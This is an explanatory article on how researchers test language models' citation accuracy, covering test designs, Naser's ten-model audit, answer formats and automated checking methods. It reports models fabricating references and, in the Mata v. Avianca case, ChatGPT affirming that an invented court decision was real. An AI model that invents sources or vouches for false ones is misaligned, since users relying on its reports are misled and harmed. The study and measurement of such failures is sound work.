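# Citation accuracy tests of language models: measuring factual recall and fabrication

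## What a citation test asks of a language model

A citation accuracy test measures how accurately a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can name published works. The tester asks the model for references, web addresses or document identifiers and looks each one up in library catalogues and online indexes. Some answers match real publications, but others describe works that don't exist. Researchers usually call these "hallucinations", the field's term for fluent text that is false or baseless. Systematic counts began in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and the problem has persisted through several generations of models. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no matching publication for 55.4% of the responses they collected.

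### How a model produces a reference

A language model writes by prediction. Software splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and the model computes how probable each token is as the next one. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers used in this calculation. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and slightly adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, shows how this process can produce facts. If a sentence about the actress who played Rose in *Titanic* breaks off before her name, the most likely continuation is "Kate Winslet".

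The model generates references the same way. When a user asks for a paper on coral reefs, it generates authors' names, then a title that plausibly follows those names, then a journal, a volume and a page, without consulting a catalogue at any step. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the weights hold no copies of the training documents, and the model chooses words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

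In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he completed in 2001. All three gave titles that were plausible for a computer scientist, but none was correct. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek's model named a thesis on algebraic methods from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama named one on learning and playing games from MIT in 2007.

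The three chatbots answered from parametric memory, meaning what a model can produce from its trained weights alone, without searching the web or being given a document. Many products now search the web. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface and web access. A system with search can copy a reference from a catalogue, so a correct reference may reveal very little about what the weights contain. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests the two conditions separately for general factual questions. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, scored 30.6% from its weights and 73.2% with a search tool, but the two question sets differ, so the gap does not measure what search adds.

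Language models can still give false citations when they have access to search. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports a trial of research agents that could search and browse. Qwen3.7-Plus gave 60 distinct citations, of which two were free of error, 31 got details of real papers wrong, and 27 were invented.

### The parts of a reference

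A reference contains several separate facts, and a model can get some right and others wrong. The table lists these facts for the reference to an early study of the subject, Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authors | William H. Walters, Esther Isabelle Wilder |
| Title | Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT |
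| Journal | *Scientific Reports* |
| Publication date | 7 September 2023 |
| Volume and issue | 13 (1) |
| Article number | 14045 |
| DOI | 10.1038/s41598-023-41032-5 |

Together these entries make up the bibliographic record, the set of facts that identifies a publication. Some are easier for a reader or a model to guess than others. Someone who knew only the subject of this study might come close to its title, but could not work out that its article number is 14045.

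The last row holds a digital object identifier (DOI), a code that points to one document. According to Dublin Core's *Digital Object Identifier*, the part before the slash is a prefix assigned to the registrant, here the journal's publisher, and the registrant chooses the part after it. A central system links the DOI to the document's current web address. If the publisher moves the article, it updates the link and the DOI stays the same. The international standard for the system, ISO's *Information and documentation* (2025), describes DOI names as opaque strings, which means that users should not expect to learn anything about the document from the characters.

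A PMID is the number that PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, gives to each of its entries. An arXiv number identifies a paper on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It is less opaque than a DOI because, in the current format, the first two digits give the year, the next two the month, and the last five the paper's place in that month's sequence. A model with a rough idea of the date could get the first four digits right but would have to recall the rest. PMIDs and arXiv numbers both run in sequence, so a made-up number will often lead to a real document other than the one cited, which can mislead a careless checker. Topaz and colleagues found a response that gave the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PMID of a paper on orthodontics.

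A URL identifies the location of a web page, not its content, so a working URL can go stale, or stop working, when a site reorganises its pages. A tester who gets an error message cannot tell from the message alone whether the URL has gone stale or the model made it up.

### Existence, description and support

Someone checking a reference can ask whether the work exists, whether the reference describes it correctly, and whether the work supports the claim it accompanies. If the work does not exist, the reference is fabricated. In practice, checkers apply this label when they cannot find the work in any index they searched, so they could mislabel a reference to an obscure but genuine pamphlet. If the work exists but a detail is wrong, such as a co-author or the DOI, the reference is misdescribed. Source support is a separate question, because a reference can be correct in every detail even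 if the cited work never makes the claim.

These checks take very different amounts of work. A program can search an index for a title and compare the authors and year. Checking support requires someone who knows the subject to read the work. Topaz and colleagues measured existence and description and left support to future research, partly because several papers may validly back the same statement.

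On 1 March 2023 a New York law firm submitted a federal court filing that contained all of these failures. Its client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador, and Avianca had replied that he sued too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, and the firm cited the results in its filing. Schwartz later testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". Avianca's lawyers could not find most of the cases, the court demanded copies, and the firm handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, the response was that it was.

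The judge, P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, identified six invented opinions and imposed a penalty of $5,000. He found bad faith, and much of his reasoning turns on how long the lawyers stood by the cases after others had questioned them. He also went through the references inside the invented *Varghese* opinion, which fail in every way a checker could look for:

- *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.* does not exist. A different case, *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, appears at the volume and page given for it.
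- *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is the name of a real case, but the opinion places it in an appeals court in 2008. The Supreme Court decided it in 1996.
- *In re Rimstat* has the right name and the right citation. It does not discuss the bankruptcy rule for which *Varghese* cites it. It concerns sanctions for misconduct by attorneys.

Castel wrote that *Zicherman* "does not exist as cited", which shows how hard it can be to distinguish a fabricated reference from an inaccurate reference to a real work. Researchers have to decide when a reference has enough wrong details to count as fabricated. Walters and Wilder accepted a work as real if both title and authors matched or nearly matched, and they counted a wrong journal name as an error in description. A stricter rule would have raised their fabrication figures for the same model output.

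### Groundedness, correctness and the fruit fly

A failed catalogue search shows that an answer is wrong, or at least that nobody can confirm it, but not where the error came from. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) distinguish grounded statements, which were in the training data, from correct statements, which agree with the facts. Their example is the belief that people use 10% of their brains. A model that repeats it is drawing on something people wrote, so the statement is grounded but false.

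The same can happen with references. If scholars have copied a wrong page number from one another's bibliographies for twenty years, a model that gives that number is reproducing its training data faithfully, and cleaner data would fix the error. An invented title has no such source. Agrawal and colleagues use "hallucination" for this kind of ungrounded text, while Kalai and colleagues use it more broadly for any plausible falsehood. A model might also invent a title that happens to belong to a real paper missing from its training data, though Agrawal and colleagues found such cases quite rare. Cheng and colleagues use "grounding" in another common sense, for whether an answer sticks to a document that the user has supplied.

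Testing groundedness properly would require access to the training data, which outsiders seldom have. Agrawal and colleagues argue that, for references, a web search for the exact title is a reasonable substitute, because publishers want people to find their articles and nearly every title in the training data will also be online. If the search finds no match, the title was probably not in the training data. A match is weaker evidence that it was, because the paper may have been published after training ended.

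Agrawal and colleagues proposed references as a "model organism" for research on hallucination, by analogy with the fruit fly in biology, in large part because references are easy to check automatically. Most facts are harder to check because they can be worded in many ways. No search for a single string will find every way of writing that Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example. A title has one correct form, and it is usually specific enough that the same words will not appear elsewhere by accident. Indexes also list titles, which makes them easy to look up. The researchers' automatic search agreed with the judgement of each of four computer scientists on at least 99 of 100 references.

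Fruit flies are useful to biologists because much of their biology carries over to other animals. The analogy is imperfect because references are an unusual kind of text. Walters and Wilder point out that replacing a word in a title with a synonym damages the reference, even if the synonym is the better word, while the same change in ordinary prose usually does no harm. A model that is bad at references could therefore be much more reliable when it explains things in its own words. Agrawal and colleagues say only that they hope their findings extend to other kinds of hallucination.

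### The first counts, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and librarians were among the first to notice problems with its references. A University of Waterloo guide, *ChatGPT and Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reproduces an exchange from 7 February 2023 in which ChatGPT listed three references, only the second of which exists. *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant*, by Hicks, quotes Hannah Rozear, a librarian at Duke University, who called a typical ChatGPT reference "a word salad of a citation".

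Walters and Wilder list six earlier studies of fabricated references from ChatGPT, five in medical fields and one in geography, although Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, dates the empirical study of the problem to Walters and Wilder. Across the six studies, 51% of 732 references were fabricated. The individual results range from 17% to 94%, and the highest is based on only 18 references.

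In a larger test in the first week of April 2023, Walters and Wilder compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by having each write short papers on 42 topics like those American universities set for first-year students, including the purpose of Stonehenge, the health effects of e-cigarettes and the economics of Brexit. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. The 84 papers contained 636 references, which the researchers looked up in Google Scholar, PubMed, WorldCat and other databases. For each apparently fabricated work, they finally checked the publisher's website and browsed the relevant journal issue where there was one.

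They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Among references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error, most often in the date or in the volume, issue and page numbers. By these figures, about a quarter of all GPT-3.5's references and a little over 60% of GPT-4's named a real work without such an error. One of the GPT-3.5 papers included a note that its bibliography entries "are not meant to represent actual sources".

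GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest for journal articles, where the fabrication rate fell from 73% to 18%. Both models fabricated 70% of the book chapters they cited, though the samples were small (10 chapters for GPT-3.5 and 23 for GPT-4). In many cases, the book that supposedly contained the chapter did not exist either.

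## How the request for a reference shapes the result

Fabrication rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because researchers set different tasks, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Walters and Wilder let ChatGPT choose its own sources, so it could cite whatever it recalled best. Other testers name a particular paper and ask for its details, or ask about a paper that doesn't exist.

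### Kinds of request

An open request names a topic and lets the model choose which works to cite. It is easy to set up because the tester needs no list of right answers. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) requested 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles, which produced about 12,000 references per model.

The design is weak because a model can fall back on famous works. Take protein structure prediction with AlphaFold, one of the topics in Naser's audit. A model asked for important papers on it can start with the 2021 *Nature* article by John Jumper and colleagues, which thousands of later papers cite. A few more such works will fill the list, and the model gets a perfect score without knowing the rest of the field. If the tester instead gives the title and first author of a 2023 study of a single protein family that four people have cited,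 and asks for the full record, knowing the *Nature* article doesn't help. The model has to produce that study's co-authors, journal and year, or admit that it can't.

The real works named by the models Naser tested had median citation counts from 359 to 1,133, depending on the model, while he puts the norm in the fields he tested at 50 to 100. But one of his two prompts asked for "the most important and influential papers", so a list of famous works was partly a correct response.

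A passage with one reference removed gives a fairer comparison, because a human author has already chosen a reference for the same place. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the citing sentences from 1,746 papers presented at language-technology conferences in 2025. They gave six models the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title and the number of works to cite. All the papers came out after the models' training had ended, so no model could have memorised the passages. The models still chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose for the same kind of point. The true difference may be smaller, because the study compared only references found in a database, and a model's attempts to cite obscure papers are probably less likely to be found there.

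Tests of this kind differ in what they accept as a right answer. Topaz and colleagues accepted any real paper, because in 50 of their 69 passages the reference they removed was itself a fabrication that had appeared in print. *CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) instead uses excerpts that could each refer to only one paper, which makes the test much closer to a known-item request.

A known-item request names or describes one work and asks for its record. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave the title and first author of each paper and asked for its entry in BibTeX, a common format for storing references. They left out the year, journal and DOI, as a researcher asking a colleague might. One advantage of this kind of request is that the tester knows which paper the entry should describe. If an entry in an open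 list is wrong, the tester can't tell whether it is a garbled record of a real paper or entirely made up.

The description can also be much vaguer. *EconCausal* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, gave 19 models the setting, cause and outcome that a study had examined and asked them to name the paper. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, got the title, an author and the journal right for an average of 22.7% of 68 papers, compared with 0.6% for open models. A model could fail this test even if its weights held the paper's full record, because it also has to connect that record to what the study examined.

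A reverse lookup gives the identifier and asks for the title. Since a DOI reveals little about the document, a correct answer suggests memory or a search rather than a guess. *GIScholarBench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested lookups in both directions with 10,865 papers on geographic information science. ChatGPT 5.3 scored highest, with 61% to 87% correct depending on the direction and the prompt. The researchers used the ordinary chat websites, where a model may have web search, so these scores can't be attributed to parametric memory.

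In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the right title for 48% of DOIs with a simple prompt, but for only 28% when the prompt told it to check the title against the paper's abstract. In such cases the models often wrote a title that suited the abstract but was not the paper's own. The abstract may have made it easier to compose a plausible title than to recall the real one.

Finally, a tester can ask about a paper that does not exist. The test must also include real papers, or a model that always answers "no" would get full marks. The tester also has to decide what "exists" means. *CiteAnchor* (2026) tells the model to accept a citation with a loosely named journal or a year that is off by one or two, but to reject a real title with the wrong authors. *GhostCite* (2026) asks whether the combination of title, authors, year and venue is accurate. A real paper cited with the year off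 by one should therefore get a "yes" in the first test and a "no" in the second.

### Choosing test papers by fame and date

The model chooses the papers in an open request, but the tester has to choose them for a known-item request or a reverse lookup. A sample of famous papers will inflate every model's score, so careful testers choose papers with a range of citation counts and publication dates.

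Rao and Callison-Burch's 931 papers come from four fields and fall into three groups. The popular group holds the most cited papers of 2010 to 2022, with a median of 500 citations in quantum computing and 3,567 in medicine. Papers in the low-citation group rank in the bottom quarter of their journal or conference, and the median in each field is seven citations or fewer. The recent group dates from 2025 and 2026 and is meant to postdate the models' training data. The popular papers probably appeared many times in that data and the low-citation ones rarely. The recent ones should be absent, so a model should have no information about them unless it can search.

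Studies define "popular" and "low-citation" papers differently. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes papers with fewer than 5,000 citations as low-citation, which would include the typical paper in Rao and Callison-Burch's popular group. A claim that models fail on "little-cited work" is therefore hard to interpret without the citation threshold.

Cutoff dates are not precise. OpenAI gives October 2024 for GPT-5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic gives August 2025 for reliable knowledge and January 2026 for the training data as a whole. A paper from July 2025 therefore postdates GPT-5's cutoff but may be in Sonnet's training data.

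Date and fame are also correlated, because new papers have had little time to collect citations. In three of the four fields, the median recent paper had none. If a model does badly on these papers, it could be because they came out after its training ended or because hardly anyone has written about them. The low-citation group helps separate these explanations, since most of its papers are obscure but old enough to have been in the training data.

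### Naser's audit of ten models

Naser's 2026 audit is one of the largest tests built on open requests. It covered 101 topics from structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. Naser gave each topic to ten models three times in each of several conditions. In the free-recall condition, the models had to list papers from memory. In a candidate-pool condition, they had to choose the five most relevant papers from a list he supplied. In a control condition, they had to explain the topic without references.

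The 15,150 responses contained 69,557 references. Naser's software searched for each one in the Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar indexes and confirmed 40,529. He counted the rest, about 42%, as fabricated.

| Model | Developer | References | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 3,555 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | 3,293 | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 8,471 | 28.9% |
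| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 8,105 | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 7,824 | 45.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 6,802 | 47.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | Mistral | 7,976 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 7,745 | 48.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 8,952 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 6,834 | 56.8% |

These are mostly small and mid-sized models. Naser left out the largest systems and those built for extended reasoning, so the table gives little information about the best models of 2026. His matching rule is also strict, and he estimates that over half of the references it rejected were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold.

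The two GPT-5 models have the lowest rates and also gave far fewer references than the others. Naser's instructions for free recall included "Only cite papers you are confident exist. List at least 8 papers." A model that can recall only three papers on a topic can't follow both instructions. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained its newer models to cite only when confidence is high, and the counts are consistent with that. If so, part of their advantage comes from stopping early, which is useful but doesn't show that they can recall more papers.

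The fabrication rate also varied by subject. It was 26.6% for language processing and AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environment, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser's explanation is that AI researchers post most of their work online for free, while structural engineers publish largely in subscription journals, which appear less in training data.

Naser also compared two ways of wording the free-recall request. The models fabricated 74.1% of references when he asked for recent works and 55.0% when he asked for what he calls "seminal" ones. All ten models did worse on recent works, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The "recent" prompt asked for advances from 2020 to 2025, while the "seminal" prompt asked for the most important and influential papers and gave no dates. His comparison is therefore closer to a measure of how much adding a date limit increases fabrication.

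The two percentages cannot cover all 69,557 references, because the overall rate would then fall between them, and it is about 42%. Only one of the ten models has an overall rate above 55.0%. The most likely explanation is that the overall figures include the candidate-pool responses, where the models chose from papers Naser had given them and so were unlikely to invent any. The number of responses fits this explanation, since each model gave 15 per topic and free recall and the control account for only nine of those. If this is right, the rates in the table understate how often the models invent references from memory.

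Naser's paper does not state which references the framing figures (74.1% and 55.0%) describe, and its statistics imply conflicting sample sizes. The reported chi-squared (917.6) and effect size (a Cramér's V of 0.115) together imply a sample of about 69,400, almost the whole set, but the same chi-squared with those two rates in groups of equal size implies only about 23,000. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but the two percentages are not suitable for quoting as general fabrication rates.

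Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) found an effect in the same direction in a separate experiment, *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* They asked four models for references on 144 questions, with and without a range of permitted publication years. The range always ended in 2025 and typically covered five years. Without the range, the researchers could confirm 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references and 23.5% of GPT-4o's. With it, they could confirm only 11.9% and 1.9%. The models almost always followed the date rule, with at most 2.6% of any model's references falling outside the range, but the researchers could not confirm most of the references.

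### Does the request cause the fabrication?

Naser's control condition produced no references in 3,030 responses. He concludes that citation hallucination is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", and that people trying to reduce it should focus on how users ask and on checking the answers.

Naser's control doesn't show what models would do if a user just asked about coral reefs and didn't mention sources. His instructions told the models not to cite specific papers, authors or references, and the question repeated the ban. The ten models obeyed 3,030 times. The software that looked for references also counted one only if it found at least two of three features: an author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or volume and page. It would have missed a passing mention such as "Smith (2019) showed that..."

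Even if a neutral control gave the same result, it would show only when models cite, not whether their explanations are true, which Naser did not check. A model that invents a paper when asked for one may invent a mechanism or a measurement when asked for an explanation, and those errors are harder to check. The request also can't explain the differences between models, because all ten received the same prompts and their fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%.

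In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under looser and stricter citation instructions. Documents written under stricter instructions had more invalid or inconsistent references. When there were no such demands, unsupported claims about the subject were the more common fault. The sample is small, but the result suggests that fabrication doesn't go away when nobody asks for a citation, and that some of it may just appear elsewhere in the text.

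Stricter requests don't all have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues also asked for a survey of related work with eight references instead of a paragraph with five. The share of references they could confirm rose from 38.1% to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet but fell from 9.0% to 2.0% for Qwen 2.5, a much weaker model on this task. In *GhostCite*, asking for 10, 20 or 30 references made no consistent difference across 13 models. A longer list seems to do little harm if the model can recall enough papers to fill it, whereas a date limit can rule out most of the papers it can recall.

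### Formats with no room for "I don't know"

Many tests require a fixed form of answer so that software can score it. The neurocritical care study *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* asked three models for ten recent references per topic, from training data only. Under the *CiteAnchor* prompt, an unsure model must lower its stated confidence but still give a single best answer. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* had models fill in a title, authors, venue, year and DOI for every reference. None of these formats has a place for a model to answer that it can't think of another paper.

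Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how much the answer format matters, though with social media posts and support tickets instead of references. In one test he showed 13 models a post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting, which the models had no way to know. He changed only the answer format. When GPT-5.5 could write freely, it made up a reaction in 2% of trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for the mood of the replies, it made one up in all 40 trials. When the form offered "insufficient evidence" as an option, it never did.

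In that test GPT-5.5 could still have ignored the form and written a refusal. Some software prevents this by blocking every token that would break the required structure as the model generates text. If a field allows only "positive", "negative" or "mixed", the model has to produce one of those words, even if it would otherwise probably have written "there are no replies to read".

Letting a model decline to answer doesn't always help. Usman ran five small open models under this kind of enforcement, with "insufficient evidence" or an empty value allowed in the fields. In 203 trials, none of them used either option for the mood, the themes or the sample reaction. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, refused to fill in the required form all 40 times, though it made up a reaction in 55% of trials when it could write freely. A strict format can therefore push a model towards refusal as well as invention.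 Usman attributes the difference to training, since it doesn't follow model size.

The type of field also affects the result. On support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 always picked a mood for the customer from the fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because that field took free text and it could write "no quote available". References have a similar mix of fields. A DOI field can usually stay empty, and in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) the model left it empty for 38 of 50 real publications and filled it in incorrectly for the other 12. If the form had required a DOI, the model would probably have given 50 answers and seemed far more prone to fabrication.

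Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) came close to running that experiment in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*. They gave three models only the DOI of a cancer trial and required one word, "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE", for whether the trial had met its main goal. The researchers describe this task as essentially impossible. The models gave a valid answer at least 97% of the time and were right in 63% to 67% of cases, while answering "POSITIVE" every time would have scored 58%. A reader who saw only the answers could not tell that they were close to guesses.

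When a prompt allows a model to decline, its measured fabrication rate depends on whether refusals are included in the total. Topaz and colleagues counted refusals separately, and 24 of the 26 models they tested declined less than 3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, on the grounds that it could not supply reliable details. It fabricated references in 10.2% of all its responses, the lowest rate in the study, but in 21.3% of the responses that gave a reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, had a fabrication rate of 13.0%, so Opus ranks ahead of it only if refusals are included.

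## How a generated reference is checked and scored

Tests that collect thousands of references use software to check them. A typical program splits each reference into its parts, searches several indexes for the title, compares the authors and year with the record it finds, looks up the identifier and assigns a label such as "real" or "fabricated". A mistake at any of these steps can make a real work look invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) documents an extreme case. The first version of that study, in January, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no existing document. In November, İlter replaced that figure with 0.14%.

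### Parsing and searching

Much of İlter's error arose before any search began. The software read the references from PDF files, where the space between a DOI and the next word can disappear. When that happened, it looked up the DOI and the stray text as one identifier, found nothing and recorded a hallucination. It also mistook pieces of tables for references. Of the 939 citations it had labelled phantoms, the second audit automatically confirmed 652 as real works, 208 matched no reference in the authors' own files, and none was a fabrication. The software had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabricated references that İlter eventually found.

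The second audit took the reference lists from the source files used to produce the PDFs. Testing a model directly is easier, because testers get its answer as plain text and can ask for a fixed format. They still have to separate the title from the journal name, since a journal name left in the title field can make the match fail.

The program then searches more than one index, because none is complete. Topaz and colleagues used PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and OpenAlex alone recovered 548 real works from outside biomedicine. Searches also fail for technical reasons, as in İlter's second audit, when one index blocked automated requests and another stopped responding partway through. İlter therefore recorded "not checked" separately from "not found", so that a failed query never counted as evidence that a work doesn't exist.

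Searching the open web finds more real works, but it also finds copies of fake references. *CiteAnchor* describes a reference to a made-up survey on deploying language models. Other web pages had repeated the reference, and three checkers accepted it even though its arXiv number belonged to a different paper. One of the checkers pointed to a page that only reproduced the title and authors.

### One reference under two rules

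Suppose a model cites "Deep learning for crack detection in bridges". The closest record in the index is "Deep learning for crack detection in concrete bridges". The year is right, but only one of the three authors matches. (Both titles are invented for this example.)

Naser gives each reference a score out of 100, with a weight of 0.6 for the title, 0.2 for the authors and 0.2 for the year. The title part is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of different words in both together. Here that is 7/8. If the author part is the share of names that match, the result is:

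100 × (0.6 × 7/8 + 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 79

A score of 80 or more makes a reference "confirmed", and 65 to 79 makes it "probable". This one misses confirmation by a point.

Topaz and colleagues compare characters instead of words. Their measure is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both titles. The generated title has 44 characters including spaces, the real one has 53, and all 44 match in order. The similarity is 88/97, or about 0.91, just above their threshold of 0.90, so the paper becomes a candidate match and a person decides whether it is the one cited. If it is, the reference counts as real regardless of errors in its author list. Those errors affect only a separate accuracy measure, which requires every listed name to match the real list in order.

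*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter title rule. For academic works, its program ignores differences in case, punctuation and hyphens, but a single missing word counts as a mismatch, so the bridge reference is classed as fake.

Small changes to the example show where each rule is weak. All three versions below have the right year.

| Generated reference | Naser | Topaz and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
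|---|---|---|---|
| "…in bridges", one of three authors right | 79, probable | 0.91, candidate | Fake |
| "…in steel bridges", one of three authors right | 73, probable | 0.91, candidate | Fake |
| Exact title, every author wrong | 80, confirmed | 1.00, candidate | Fake |

A paper on steel bridges would be a different paper, but compared character by character, its title is as close a match as the one that is only missing a word. Topaz and colleagues therefore reviewed every candidate by hand. İlter used an automatic check that requires every significant word of five letters or more in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record. "Steel" has none here, so the match fails.

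The last row matters more in practice. Under Naser's formula, an exact title and the right year add up to 80, so a reference with entirely invented authors can pass as confirmed. Wrong authors are common. Of the references that Topaz and colleagues traced to a real paper through an identifier, only about half had a correct author list.

### Looking up the identifier

An identifier that resolves (leads to a document) is weak evidence that the reference is correct. PMIDs run in sequence, so most invented ones lead to some paper, and wrong DOIs often resolve too. İlter's automated check found 41 real works cited with a faulty identifier. For 30 of them, the identifier led to a different work (19 DOIs and 11 arXiv numbers), and only five had a DOI that didn't resolve.

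The checker has to fetch the title registered under the reference's PMID or DOI and compare it with the cited title. Topaz and colleagues call a reference "verifiable" only if its title matches a real paper and a PMID or DOI leads to that same paper. If the title is real but no identifier leads to it, they call the reference a "partial match".

A correct identifier can also make an inaccurate reference look valid. İlter found a reference to Self-Refine, a 2023 paper on language models, that had the right arXiv number but an invented author list and extra words in the title. A program that checked only the number would have found a real paper and reported no problem.

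An identifier that doesn't resolve also doesn't prove that the work is invented. The ACM, a large computing society, displays some codes beginning with 10.5555 as if they were DOIs. Nobody has registered these codes, so they never resolve, and an author who copies one correctly will fail the test.

### Testing a web address

No register lists every web page that has ever existed, so a tester has to request each URL from its server. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) did this in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* and read the status code that came back. Code 200 means that the server delivered a page, and 404 means that it found none. They counted timeouts, failed connections and all codes in the 400s and 500s except 403 as "non-resolving". They excluded 403, which means that the server refused access, because publishers often send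 it to automated visitors.

They then looked up each non-resolving URL in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. They classified the URL as stale if the archive held a copy from any date and as hallucinated if it held none.

Rao and colleagues describe the resulting rates of invented references, 3% to 13% depending on the model, as conservative lower bounds. However, the archive doesn't cover the whole web, so a real page that vanished before anyone archived it counts as invented, which inflates the rates. They acknowledge this, but argue that other errors lower the rates by more.

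Their evidence for this is weak. They reopened 600 URLs with ambiguous responses in a real browser and found that 89% were live or blocked. That mostly shows they were right to leave such URLs out of the count, since only the other 11% could be missed failures. About half of the 65 failed connections in the sample led to a working site. The main test counted failed connections as non-resolving, so it probably misclassified some live pages.

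Some errors make the rates too low. Some sites return a normal page for any address, so an invented URL can look live or even have an archived copy. Nobody has measured which errors are larger, so "lower bound" is too strong. Testers could also look up the working URLs in the archive. The share without a saved copy would give a rough estimate of how often the test misclassifies a real page as invented.

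### Unindexed works and multiple versions

The software in İlter's second audit could not settle 326 references, so İlter checked them with the help of an AI assistant. Only 13 were fabricated. Of the rest, 189 were real, some under a later title, and 19 were real but missing from every index the software had searched. Another 79 were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar material, 18 were real works whose entries had been damaged, and eight were altered or unresolved. Gaps in index coverage may also explain part of the difference between subjects in Naser's audit, if more of the structural engineering literature lies outside his three indexes.

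Even a correct reference to an indexed paper may not match the database record. Researchers often post a preprint, present a revised version at a conference and later publish a journal article, so one work can have two or three different years and venues. CiteAudit allows a gap of up to two years between preprint and publication. This prevents many false alarms, but it also accepts some references in which the model got the year wrong.

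A paper's title can also change between versions. The arXiv lookup service reports only the latest title, so İlter also compared each reference with the title of the first version. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of the computing education literature, found that most suspicious references were mismatched records, valid variants or ordinary citation errors.

### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

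A tester can recheck a sample of the references flagged as fabricated to estimate how many are real. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references that had scored below 65, and it found that eight (10.7%) were real. If a test flags 40% of references as fabricated and 10.7% of those are real, the corrected fabrication rate is 0.40 × (1 − 0.107), or about 36%. Because the sample was small, the true share of real references could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%, which puts the corrected rate between 32% and 38%.

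A full correction also adds the fabrications that the checker accepted. Naser rechecked 75 confirmed references and found no fabrications, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 4%, which would add as much as 2.4 points in this example.

Naser's own headline rates need a much larger correction. In his methods section, he classifies only references scoring below 65 as hallucinated, but in his main results he counts every reference scoring below 80. The main results therefore include the "probable" band, which makes up 58% of the references he counted as fabricated. In the recheck, 71 of 75 references from that band, about 95%, were real.

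In his sensitivity analysis, about 16,900 of the 29,028 references counted as fabricated were in the probable band, and 12,100 scored below 65. If 5% of the first group and 89% of the second were really invented, the total is about 11,700, or 17% of all references instead of 42%. Like the original 42%, this figure probably mixes free recall with the candidate-pool responses.

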